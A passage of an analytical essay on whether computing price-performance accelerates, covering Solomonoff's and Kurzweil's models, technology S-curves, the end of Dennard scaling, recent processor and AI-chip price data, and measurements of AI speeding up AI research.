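Solomonoff printed 11.11 years, which is about a tenth of a year too long. His other two results, 4.62 years for R = 1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, are too long by about the same amount. These errors are harmless and may come from integrating in coarse steps. The growth comes late. The community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. Money matters less than one might expect, because cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

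Kurzweil's model also assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and this assumption fails for chips. For chips, φ is about 0.8, which adds a factor of x^(−0.2) to Solomonoff's second equation and makes each improvement in computing harder than the last. With R = 0.1, the model then reaches infinity after 14.6 years instead of 11.0. At constant spending, diminishing returns remove the singularity only if φ is zero or negative, which is well below any value in the chip data.

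Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, and he said the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling. He also added two afterthoughts whose effects roughly cancel. The hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had guessed, but one large machine should accomplish more than the same capacity divided among separate scientists, because its parts can share all their knowledge.

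None of this can explain the late twentieth-century bend. In Solomonoff's model, c stays at 1 until machines can do research on their own, which no computer of the 1980s could do. Computers of that decade helped human designers, as in Moravec's third equation.

### What automated design did in the 1980s and 1990s

If each generation of computers had still doubled performance, the shorter design cycle that Moravec reported would have cut the doubling time from two years to under nine months. But the fastest doubling time Moravec gives is 12 months, so a nine-month generation improved performance by only about 70%. The cycle was therefore shorter partly because each generation improved less.

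A faster design cycle might also have had mostly a one-time effect. Suppose chips improve at their own pace, and a computer maker must choose its chips when design begins. A two-year project then ends with a machine built around two-year-old chips. Cutting the project to nine months lets the maker use chips that are 15 months newer. At Nordhaus's average growth rate for 1945 to 1985, that would make the machine about 57% better. Later projects would keep this advantage but not add to it. Spread over a decade, the gain would raise the measured growth rate by 0.045 a year, compared with 0.31 for the late bend in Nordhaus's averages.

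Automated design could cause a lasting bend only by speeding up the chips themselves, and in his history of chipmaking Moravec mostly credits improvements in manufacturing. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, engineers warned that progress was nearly over. Manufacturers kept going by using light of shorter wavelengths, a more precise way of adding impurities to silicon, lower voltages, and better insulation and cooling. Many of these solutions "had been waiting in research labs for years", and companies put "enormous resources" into making them work in production. Because more money brought these improvements into use, they fit an explanation based on spending better than one based on computers designing computers.

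Cheaper computing did not always give researchers more of it, either. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec describes how AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets per machine fell about as fast as prices, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. Total computing power rose greatly because there were many more machines, but each project had no more than before. Moravec's equation assumes that progress in computing reaches researchers, but for thirty years it reached those in his own field mostly as lower costs.

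Design automation was still essential. Intel's first processor had about 2,250 transistors, and an engineer who placed one a minute could have laid it out in a working week. At the same pace, the 42 million transistors of Intel's processor from 2000 would have taken one person about 350 years. Progress would surely have slowed without software to place and check transistors, so the tools may have kept the growth rate steady without raising it.

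The chip data supports this interpretation. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort while designers were getting better computers every year, so their φ of 0.8 is the net effect of better tools and harder problems. Because φ is below 1, computer-aided design was too weak to make density growth accelerate by itself. It may have done more to improve how processors used their transistors, but Moravec gives no measure of that, such as design hours per chip.

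### AI research as a test of the loop

In 2026 several researchers tried to measure a similar loop in software, where AI models help to build better AI models. The most detailed attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys at the AI company Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration.

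The estimate of a doubling is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

If the doubling is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of better methods and the computing used to train it. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so if methods supplied half of the earlier growth rate, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

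Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods depends on the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labor. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the current increase in labor at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported informally. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives a much lower bound, calculating that if employees add eight times as much code per day as before AI, their productivity has plausibly more than doubled.

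In Solomonoff's equation, ten times as much research labor would produce ten times the growth rate. In Cotra's calculation, the same increase only doubles the overall pace, because training compute and experiments do not speed up with the researchers. If c is replaced with its square root in Solomonoff's second equation, the solution reaches infinity after 17.9 years instead of 11.0, so the feedback is much weaker but could still produce runaway growth.

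*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. It uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Ten times the labor with the same computing gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing, and AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when that added computing is counted separately.

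The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute the acceleration from extra computing to AI, since AI may have been the reason for buying it. The same ambiguity affects the 1980s, when better computers created the larger market that paid for chip research. The distinction matters for a forecast because a shortage of chips or funds could stop the acceleration that comes from extra computing while AI systems kept improving.

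These studies measure the improvement of AI models, and their results do not carry over directly to chip design. A comparable test for chips would measure the engineering hours and elapsed time for similar designs made with and without AI. Even a large saving in design time might have a modest effect, because manufacturing and testing take time too. If design took half the time needed to bring out a new chip, making design ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.8 times faster, by Amdahl's formula.

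The most striking recent bend is also in software. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate.

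AI assistance may have contributed to the break, but a forum user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. The post points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use its existing computing capacity for several larger training runs. If so, the steep section is partly a delayed catch-up, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

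Whatever the cause, the loss is a property of models. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it measures how well a model compresses the information in text. Chips affect it only through the amount of computing used in training, which a company can increase by buying more chips at the same price or running them for longer. Better training methods lower the loss with no new hardware. Price-performance has not shown a similar break. Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips since 2023 is 0.40 a year, lower than the 0.67 that Nordhaus found for computers from 1985 to 2006, although the two series measure different things. Any help that the AI models of 2026 give to chip designers would also take time to reach the market.

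## New technologies taking over from exhausted ones

Growing budgets and better design tools can only speed up a technology that still has room to improve. Every technology eventually runs out of room, so a rival explanation attributes the long-run curve to new technologies replacing old ones. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil distinguished a single technology, whose progress levels off, from technology as a whole, which he saw as "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. The increasing steepness matters most here, because equally steep curves would produce no bend in long-run growth.

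### How S-curves join into a line

The usual equation for an S-curve is the logistic,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ))),

where K is the technology's limit and τ is the date at which it reaches half of that limit. Its growth rate is r(1 − y/K), which begins close to r, falls to half of r at the date τ, and then approaches zero. On a logarithmic plot the S disappears, leaving a straight line that bends over and goes flat.

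Suppose an old technology's performance doubles every year at first and reaches half its limit in year 0. By year 4 it has almost stopped improving. Its successor has a limit a thousand times higher, and buyers switch as soon as the successor is better. The long-run line then follows the better technology at each date (the envelope of the two curves). Performance rises a thousandfold between the date the old technology reaches half its limit and the date its successor does, so the average growth rate is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, divided by the number of years between those dates.

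| Successor's early doubling time | Year it takes over | Years between half-limits | Average growth rate (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | 0.35 (2 years) |
| 6 months | 10 | 15 | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 6 months | 5 | 10 | 0.69 (1 year) |
| 1 year | 30 | 40 | 0.17 (4 years) |

If earlier technologies had also followed one another every 20 years, the successor in the top row would keep the envelope straight, apart from some wobbling. A successor that improves faster or arrives sooner bends the envelope upward. If the successor arrives in year 30, buyers see almost no progress for 25 years.

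*Big and Small* (2010) describes how each design of particle accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling until a new one replaced it. Operating energy rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years, and the overall curve across designs was a plain exponential with a growth rate of 0.38 per year. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar pattern in hard drives, whose storage density doubled nearly every year for two and a half decades while five basic technologies succeeded one another.

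The cost of DNA sequencing roughly followed Moore's law until 2008, when a new generation of machines took over and the trend bent. The price of sequencing a person's genome then fell from $340,000 to $4,200 in seven years, a growth rate of 0.63 per year in genomes per dollar. We can't tell from two prices how much of this fall was a jump and how much was a lasting change of slope.

It can also be hard to tell when a technology has reached its limit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites Henderson's 1995 study of the optical equipment that prints patterns on chips. The equipment's performance had seemed to flatten, but this did not last.

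### Kurzweil's five stages

Kurzweil divided the century into five stages by computing technology: mechanical and electromechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He wrote that when one technology is exhausted, another "picks up the pace". Nordhaus gives dates for similar stages, though his last one begins with the microprocessor rather than the first integrated circuits. The table compares these dates with Nordhaus's growth rates for computing per dollar.

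| Change | Dates of the newer technology in Nordhaus's data | Growth rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical to relay | 1939–1944 | Too brief to measure |
| Relay to vacuum tube | 1942–1961 | 0.006, then 0.45 |
| Vacuum tube to transistor | 1956–1979 | 0.45, then 0.43 |
| Transistor to microprocessor | 1971 onward | 0.36, then 0.22 |
| None (the late bend) | 1985 | 0.22, then 0.74 |

Only the move to vacuum tubes coincides with an upward bend. Moravec likewise reported a steady doubling every two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, when both transistors and integrated circuits arrived. The bend that Gray put at the transistor probably reflects the wartime jump.

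Microprocessors overtook larger machines on speed per dollar well before 1985. This weakens a defense that could be made of the five stages, that microprocessors began far behind and bent the curve only when they overtook larger machines. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists the Altair 8800, a microcomputer kit of 1975, at $395 and an estimated 0.028 MIPS, about four times the speed per dollar of the best minicomputer on the list at the time. A kit is not a finished computer, and the speed is an estimate, but an error would have to be large to move the crossing by a decade. Microcomputers did spread through the market, and through Nordhaus's sample, later, so the changeover may still have contributed to the measured bend.

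The stages did not get shorter either. By Nordhaus's dates, tubes arrived three years after relays, transistors 14 years after tubes, and microprocessors 15 years after transistors. Microprocessors were still in use when his data ended 35 years later. Kurzweil, by contrast, claimed that the time between such shifts was halving every decade, and *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* suggests that a superexponential curve could have "increasingly short logistic curves" on top of it.

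Nagy and colleagues declined to interpret the breakpoints in their two-piece curves as technological revolutions. They also pointed out that if a model allows two trends, nothing rules out a third in the future.

### Six waves within the chip

Five stages may be too few, since chipmakers have replaced their own methods many times. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre in each year's densest chip from Fairchild, and later Intel, between 1959 and 2013. They found six waves, in which density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then barely changed for at least three. The growth rates in the last column come from comparing each wave's limit and midpoint with those of the wave before.

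| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% of limit | Limit (transistors per mm²) | Growth rate since previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 0.49 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 0.26 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 0.22 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 0.39 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 0.29 |

(For the last limit, the paper prints a figure a thousand times higher, which lies outside its own error range and must be a misprint.)

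Burg and Ausubel link the earliest of the six waves to the planar transistor, the third to the silicon-gate process behind Intel's first microprocessors, and the last to printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers. The six waves fit better than two exponentials with doubling times of 17 and 33 months, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

The flat years are less convincing than the fit suggests. The procedure for locating the waves searched for a steep rise followed by at least four nearly level years, so it was likely to find plateaus. The data include only one chip a year, almost all from one company at a time, so a plateau could also reflect the company's release schedule. Burg and Ausubel note that a manufacturer needs time to earn back its investment in one process before it pays for the next.

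If the waves are real, they are evidence against a cascade in which each curve is steeper than the last. The last wave was the slowest of the six, and density grew fastest at the beginning. Growth sped up from the wave centred on 1991 to the one centred on 1999, but only after slowing during the 1980s, when Nordhaus's price-performance curve turned upward.

### The wartime move to electronics

The switch to vacuum tubes is the best case for the idea that computing growth bends when a new technology replaces an exhausted one. The switch could have bent the curve by causing a one-time jump, by starting a faster trend, or because the war brought money and engineers into electronics.

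Computing speed certainly jumped when vacuum tubes replaced relays. *Electronics, Technology and Computer Science, 1940-1975* (Ceruzzi, 1989) reports that the relay calculators of Bell Laboratories and Konrad Zuse did three to five operations a second. Tubes made a machine about a thousand times faster for a modest extra investment. A. D. Booth of Birkbeck College in London built a computer called ARC from relays to save time and money, but began replacing them with tubes almost as soon as he finished. In McCallum's list, ENIAC offered 165 times as much speed per dollar as the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine completed a year earlier.

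Growth stayed above its old pace because tube computers kept improving. In McCallum's figures, speed per dollar rose about a hundredfold between ENIAC in 1945 and the IBM 704 in 1956, which also used tubes. That is a growth rate of 0.42, achieved without transistors and close to Nordhaus's rate for the whole post-war period. The next IBM tube machine on the list, the 709 of 1958, offered less than half the 704's speed per dollar, while the transistorized 7090 of 1959 offered nearly eight times as much as the 704. This looks like one S-curve flattening and another taking over, although three machines from one manufacturer are thin evidence.

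Much of the improvement during the tube era came from parts of the computer other than the tubes. Fast circuits helped little while a machine read its instructions from paper tape or punched cards. In 1945 John von Neumann's draft report on a planned computer, EDVAC, spread the idea of keeping instructions and data together in one fast memory. Memory then became the main obstacle. The UNIVAC I of 1951 stored data as pulses travelling through a delay line, while the IBM 704 used magnetic cores and gave about 17 times as much speed per dollar. The fast trend after the war seems to have come from removing one bottleneck after another, which was worthwhile because tubes were fast.

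The switch from relays to vacuum tubes raised the growth rate through an interaction between technologies, though not between steady exponentials. When relays did the arithmetic, faster memory would have helped little because the relays were the slowest step. Tubes made progress in memory valuable. Engineers could then improve several parts that were still far from their limits, so growth sped up without computers helping to design better computers.

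The war's main contribution was radar. A radio set of the time had four or five tubes, while a radar set typically had more than a hundred and handled rapid, separate pulses, as a computer does. Employment in the American electronics industry rose from 110,000 to 560,000 between 1939 and 1945. After the war, computer builders could draw on cheap mass-produced parts and experienced engineers. They also adopted the mercury delay line, which had stored radar pulses, as memory in four of the first five stored-program computers in the United States and Britain. Ceruzzi considers these wartime changes mainly unrelated to the building of computers.

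In *transcending moores law* (2009), Steve Jurvetson argues that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. That may be true of recessions, but the largest bend in the record falls in the middle of a world war, and radar provides a specific reason for it. The war is a poorer explanation for the decades of fast growth that followed. The fivefold rise in employment is far short of the 75-fold surge in effort that the resource model needed, though industry-wide employment is only a rough guide to computer research. Most likely, the war brought electronic computing forward by some years, and the new technology's room for improvement kept growth fast.

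### Why a successor would improve faster

The succession of technologies explains well why growth continues. Companies move to a new technology as the old one nears the point where its growth slows, a practice business strategists call "technology jumping". This sustains exponential growth only if progress continues at three levels.

Engineers can double the number of components on a chip by shrinking each one's sides to about 0.7 of their former length, because a chip consists of vast numbers of similar parts. They must also remove bottlenecks in the rest of the computer's memory and communication, or the faster chip will sit idle. The community of users has to grow too, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern that Muir and colleagues call Rock's law. If chip prices stay the same, chip makers need a larger market to pay for the next factory.

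The mathematics behind this argument is strongest for user growth. If each user persuades others at a fixed rate, the number of users grows exponentially until the market nears saturation, which again gives a logistic curve. No comparable mechanism sets the pace at which engineers shrink components or invent successor technologies. Even if all three levels grow at constant rates, their combined growth bends only when one of them becomes or stops being a bottleneck. The argument offers a reason for growth to last, but none for it to accelerate.

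Once a technology has stopped improving, a successor will eventually overtake it, even if the successor improves more slowly than the old technology once did. Something other than replacement must therefore make the new curves steeper, and Kurzweil again proposed better design tools and growing resources. Both explanations rely on interactions between trends, and they face the same difficulties with S-curves as without them.

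Another reason is physical. Electronic devices switch faster than moving metal parts, and Kurzweil himself noted that shrinking a circuit makes room for more transistors and makes them faster, because electrons have less distance to travel. A technology that improves through shrinking can therefore have a steeper growth line than one that does not, but the slope depends on the device rather than on how much computing came before. Someone studying relays in 1939 could not have calculated the slope for a later device from the relays' past progress.

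No comparable successor technology arrived in the late twentieth century, so that period needs a different explanation. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the faster fall in computer prices that began in 1995 to a shorter product cycle among chipmakers, which competition had cut from three years to two. If each generation still brought the same improvement, the growth rate would rise by half. In the desktop prices that Berndt and colleagues measured, it rose by about a quarter between the early and late 1990s. A growing computer market may have attracted the extra competitors. If so, progress did speed itself up, but through rivalry between firms rather than through a new technology. The shorter cycle also came a decade after the bend of 1985, so it could not have started it, and the article warned that the acceleration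 might be temporary.

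## The slowdown after 2004 and the surge in AI computing

The faster growth of the late 1990s was temporary. From about 2004, processor clocks almost stopped getting faster because of heat, although manufacturers kept packing more transistors onto each chip.

### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

Transistors switch on and off in time with a clock, and every switch uses a little energy. The power a working transistor draws is roughly

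P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage in the same proportion. If both fall to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip has double the transistors and a 40% faster clock but gives off no more heat. This pattern is called Dennard scaling.

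It works only while the voltage keeps falling.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock 40% faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and engineers have to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt, roughly ten times as much current leaks through a transistor that is supposed to be off. This leakage was negligible for decades. By the early 2000s it was a large part of a chip's power use, and *Economics after Moore's Law* describes processors that "simply ran too hot". Lowering the voltage further would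 have added more heat than it removed.

The slowdown after 2004 came largely from trends that had been running for decades. A chip's total power is the sum of switching power and leakage. Leakage started out tiny but grew much faster than switching power, until it made up a significant part of the total. The relation between threshold voltage and leakage is basic physics, so someone in 1980 could in principle have predicted that Dennard scaling would end, though not the exact year.

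*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) splits the earlier gains into two factors. Each generation of chips had a clock about 40% faster, and better designs added another 41%, following a rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows as the square root of its transistor count. Multiplied together, these gains doubled performance. Without the faster clock, each generation adds only 41%, so the growth rate halves even if transistor counts keep doubling on schedule.

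Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. A second core can double the work done when a job splits into independent parts, which is a better use of the transistors than a 41% gain. It doesn't speed up a job whose steps must run in order. Most programs fall in between, with a speedup given by Amdahl's formula.

Transistors kept getting cheaper for a few more years. In 2011 manufacturers began standing them on their sides to save space. The fall in cost per transistor began to level off at about that time, according to *Economics after Moore's Law*. Intel later lengthened its development cycle from two years to three, which cuts the growth rate by a third if each generation brings the same improvement.

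Zhang proposes replacing these bends with one smooth curve, in which the logarithm of transistor density grows as t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This curve slows much too gently. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.3 years in 2022, but Zhang puts the actual doubling time by then at more than three years.

### Coyle and Hampton's processor prices

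Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 to find out how much of this slowdown reached buyers. They measured performance with the SPEC benchmarks, suites of real programs for tasks such as video compression, chess and weather modeling. A "speed" score is based on how long a machine takes to finish one task, and a "rate" score on how many tasks it finishes in a given time, so the rate score rewards extra cores. Each kind of score has one version for whole-number arithmetic and one for decimal arithmetic.

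Coyle and Hampton matched these scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices and fitted connected straight lines whose slopes could change in 2005 and 2015. They picked 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around 2004, so the fit is not independent evidence for the date of that bend. They give the average annual declines in cost as 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4%, but these are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, not ordinary percentages. The table converts them into growth rates of computing per dollar.

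| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, whole numbers | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Speed, decimals | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Rate, whole numbers | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Rate, decimals | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Average yearly fall in cost | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Average doubling time | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

The rate scores before 2005 agree well with the 0.61 that Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006. After 2005 the two speed scores fall by a little under half, close to what Zhang's two factors imply for a chip whose clock speed has stopped rising.

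Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing began to slow only in the mid-2010s. In the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), they move the date to 2010. Neither date fits their table, in which the average growth rate more than halved after 2005. The drop is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks.

The conclusion holds for performance when prices are ignored, since rate scores kept rising at about the old pace until 2015. If throughput did not slow but throughput per dollar did, buyers must have been paying more for chips with more cores. Part of the gap may also come from how Coyle and Hampton priced machines with several chips. They multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they think overstates the cost.

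The figures after 2015 are the least reliable. On one benchmark, computing became about 15% more expensive each year. Coyle and Hampton attribute this partly to demand from AI and partly to pandemic chip shortages, though the slowdown had begun before the shortages. The benchmark suite also changed in 2006 and 2017, close to both breakpoints. Coyle and Hampton linked the versions through machines tested on both, but an error at a link could exaggerate a bend, as in Nordhaus's index.

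Graphics processing units (GPUs) were improving faster. They were first made for video games and do thousands of simple calculations at once, which makes them well suited to AI. Their computing per dollar, in 32-bit operations, grew at 0.33 a year from 2006 to 2015 and at 0.19 from 2015 to 2022. Coyle and Hampton combined them with ordinary processors in several ways because nobody knows how much of the world's computing each kind does. If GPUs rose from 1% of use in 2006 to about half by the end, the combined growth rates are 0.45, 0.21 and 0.19. In this version, the slowdown of the mid-2010s almost disappears and the one in 2005 remains, which is the reverse of their stated conclusion.

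### Real gains and shorter numbers

AI chips have improved even faster since 2023, at a rate of 0.40 a year according to Epoch AI. But some reported gains in AI hardware come from calculating with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doubles its peak operations per dollar on the same chip.

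Switching to lower-precision numbers is useful because AI models still work with imprecise arithmetic, but it cannot go on for long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit between 2019 and 2025. Halving the number of bits twice over a decade would add 0.14 a year to the growth of raw operations. Once a chip uses 4-bit numbers, their length can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

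One way to remove this effect is to compare speeds on numbers of the same length. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers rose 36% a year. Pilz and colleagues quote 38% at 16 bits and 28% at 32 bits. These growth rates are for speed per chip and don't account for price.

Epoch AI's price-performance series uses another method, multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers. The H100's result is then the same in both formats, so shorter numbers alone do not raise it. The 49% annual gain is therefore a hardware gain in this sense. But it is a gain in theoretical peak performance, which includes circuits that only multiply matrices, so programs that do other work may benefit much less.

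Among Nvidia's chips alone, the best value on sale rose from 0.80 on Epoch AI's scale in early 2023 to 2.33 in late 2025, a growth rate of 0.39 a year, so the gain does not come merely from buyers moving to cheaper brands. It does not look like an acceleration either, because the 37-fold gain per dollar between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and GB300 of 2025 works out at a similar 0.40 a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the improvement at 35% a year, a growth rate of 0.30, but its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the newer estimate.

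Memory is again becoming a bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. A bottleneck would produce such a rise, but so would a memory shortage or designers choosing to add more memory to each chip.

### Twenty years of new data for the old curves

Kurzweil published his double exponential in 2001, and Nagy and colleagues fitted their curves to data that ended before 2011. Later data can test both, because growth on any superexponential curve is faster after 2004 than before.

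| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Ordinary processors | GPUs and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2015 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.33 (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.78 | – | 0.40 |

Every measured rate is well below both the formula's rate and the rate of 0.67 that Nordhaus found for 1985 to 2006. The formula gives a gain of about 56,000-fold from 2006 to 2022, while GPUs gained about 70-fold.

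Growth rates within one kind of chip could miss the jump in computing per dollar that buyers got by switching from ordinary processors to GPUs, but a comparison of levels would include it. For 2023, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000, about 140 times what the AMD RX 7600 graphics card offered. The formula reaches that card's level in 2016.

Ordinary exponentials also failed to predict the slowdown, because a line drawn through the last two decades of Nordhaus's data would have continued at the same slope. Nagy and colleagues could not rule out a third trend, and one did follow, with slower growth.

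### Which trend to extrapolate

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the century-long curve against this kind of evidence. It responds to researchers who had found a doubling time of two to three years in recent data. In 2022, Epoch AI had estimated 2.07 years for the GPUs typically used in AI research and 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs at any time. The post argues that such estimates cover only one technology, which will follow an S-curve and then give way to another. It also argues that anyone who had extrapolated a plain exponential during the past hundred years would have guessed too low, and that the error would have grown with each decade.

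A former chip designer replied with a list of the cheapest computing on record. Performance per dollar rose about a hundredfold from 1997 to 2003, another hundredfold by 2012 and another by 2023. These steps took six, nine and eleven years, so the exponential growth rate fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and then 0.42 per year. The list includes GPUs and tracks the best value regardless of technology, which answers the objection about narrow windows. A plain exponential fitted to the first step would have predicted a thousandfold gain over the next nine years, ten times the actual gain.

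The post describes the same history as an unbroken trend, probably mainly because of the graph's scale. Kurzweil's formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a machine that falls short by a factor of 100 is only a tenth of the graph's height below the line. That gap is easy to overlook, but it amounts to seven years of progress.

The post's author also argues that chip prices could collapse as demand for AI grows, which would raise price-performance even if chips improve slowly. Another commenter points to Nvidia's profit margins, reportedly 80 to 90% of the sale price, and suggests that selling chips at close to manufacturing cost would raise price-performance tenfold.

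The chip designer thought this too generous, because the reported manufacturing cost excludes research and may also exclude testing and packaging. In the financial year to January 2024, Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue and $33 billion in operating income. If it had charged only enough to cover its costs, including research, its customers would have got about 2.2 times as much per dollar. Epoch AI's data suggests a similar margin. Google's TPU v6e chip offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturers.

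A price cut of that size would cause a one-time jump and leave the later growth rate unchanged. AMD, which made the record-setting card of 2023, earned only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue, so it had little room to cut. So far demand has pushed prices up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30% that year.

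Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and reliable circuits need much more. But according to Zhang, even the old, faster trend in energy efficiency would not have reached the limit until about 2050, so the limit cannot determine a forecast for 2030.

Almost three years of data now bear on the dispute. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the post's accelerating curve implies a gain of about eightfold, while the recent rate of doubling every two to three years implies 1.9-fold to 2.6-fold. The average AI chip sold gained 2.5-fold, or 3-fold along Epoch AI's fitted line. The recent rate predicted the gain much better, although its estimate was slightly low. It would still fail if a new kind of hardware took over, as the post's author expects, but the accelerating curve gives no date for that change.

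### Training compute as a product

Training compute, the total number of operations it takes to train an AI model, has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, it grew 4.1-fold a year (a growth rate of 1.41) among notable models from 2010 to May 2024, or about 400 million times in fourteen years. Gains in GPU price-performance alone, even at their faster rate before 2015, would have increased training compute only a hundredfold.

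The rest becomes clear when training compute is written as a product:

training compute = speed per dollar × spending on the machine × training time.

The growth rates of the three factors add. Pilz and colleagues estimated the first two, hardware spending and speed per dollar, from the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar rose 1.3-fold. They also cite an estimate that the length of the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year.

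| Factor | Yearly increase | Growth rate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar | 1.3-fold | 0.27 | 22% |
| Spending on the machine | 1.9-fold | 0.64 | 51% |
| Training time | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | 27% |
| Product | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 100% |

The product is somewhat less than the 4.2-fold annual growth of the largest training runs, mainly because the table includes government machines and counts only 16-bit arithmetic. For company-owned machines, with each chip rated in its fastest number format, performance rose 3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the annual growth in training time gives the 4.2-fold increase.

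Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 differently, into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). This division understates the role of money because part of the growth attributed to faster chips came from companies buying newer chips that cost several times as much.

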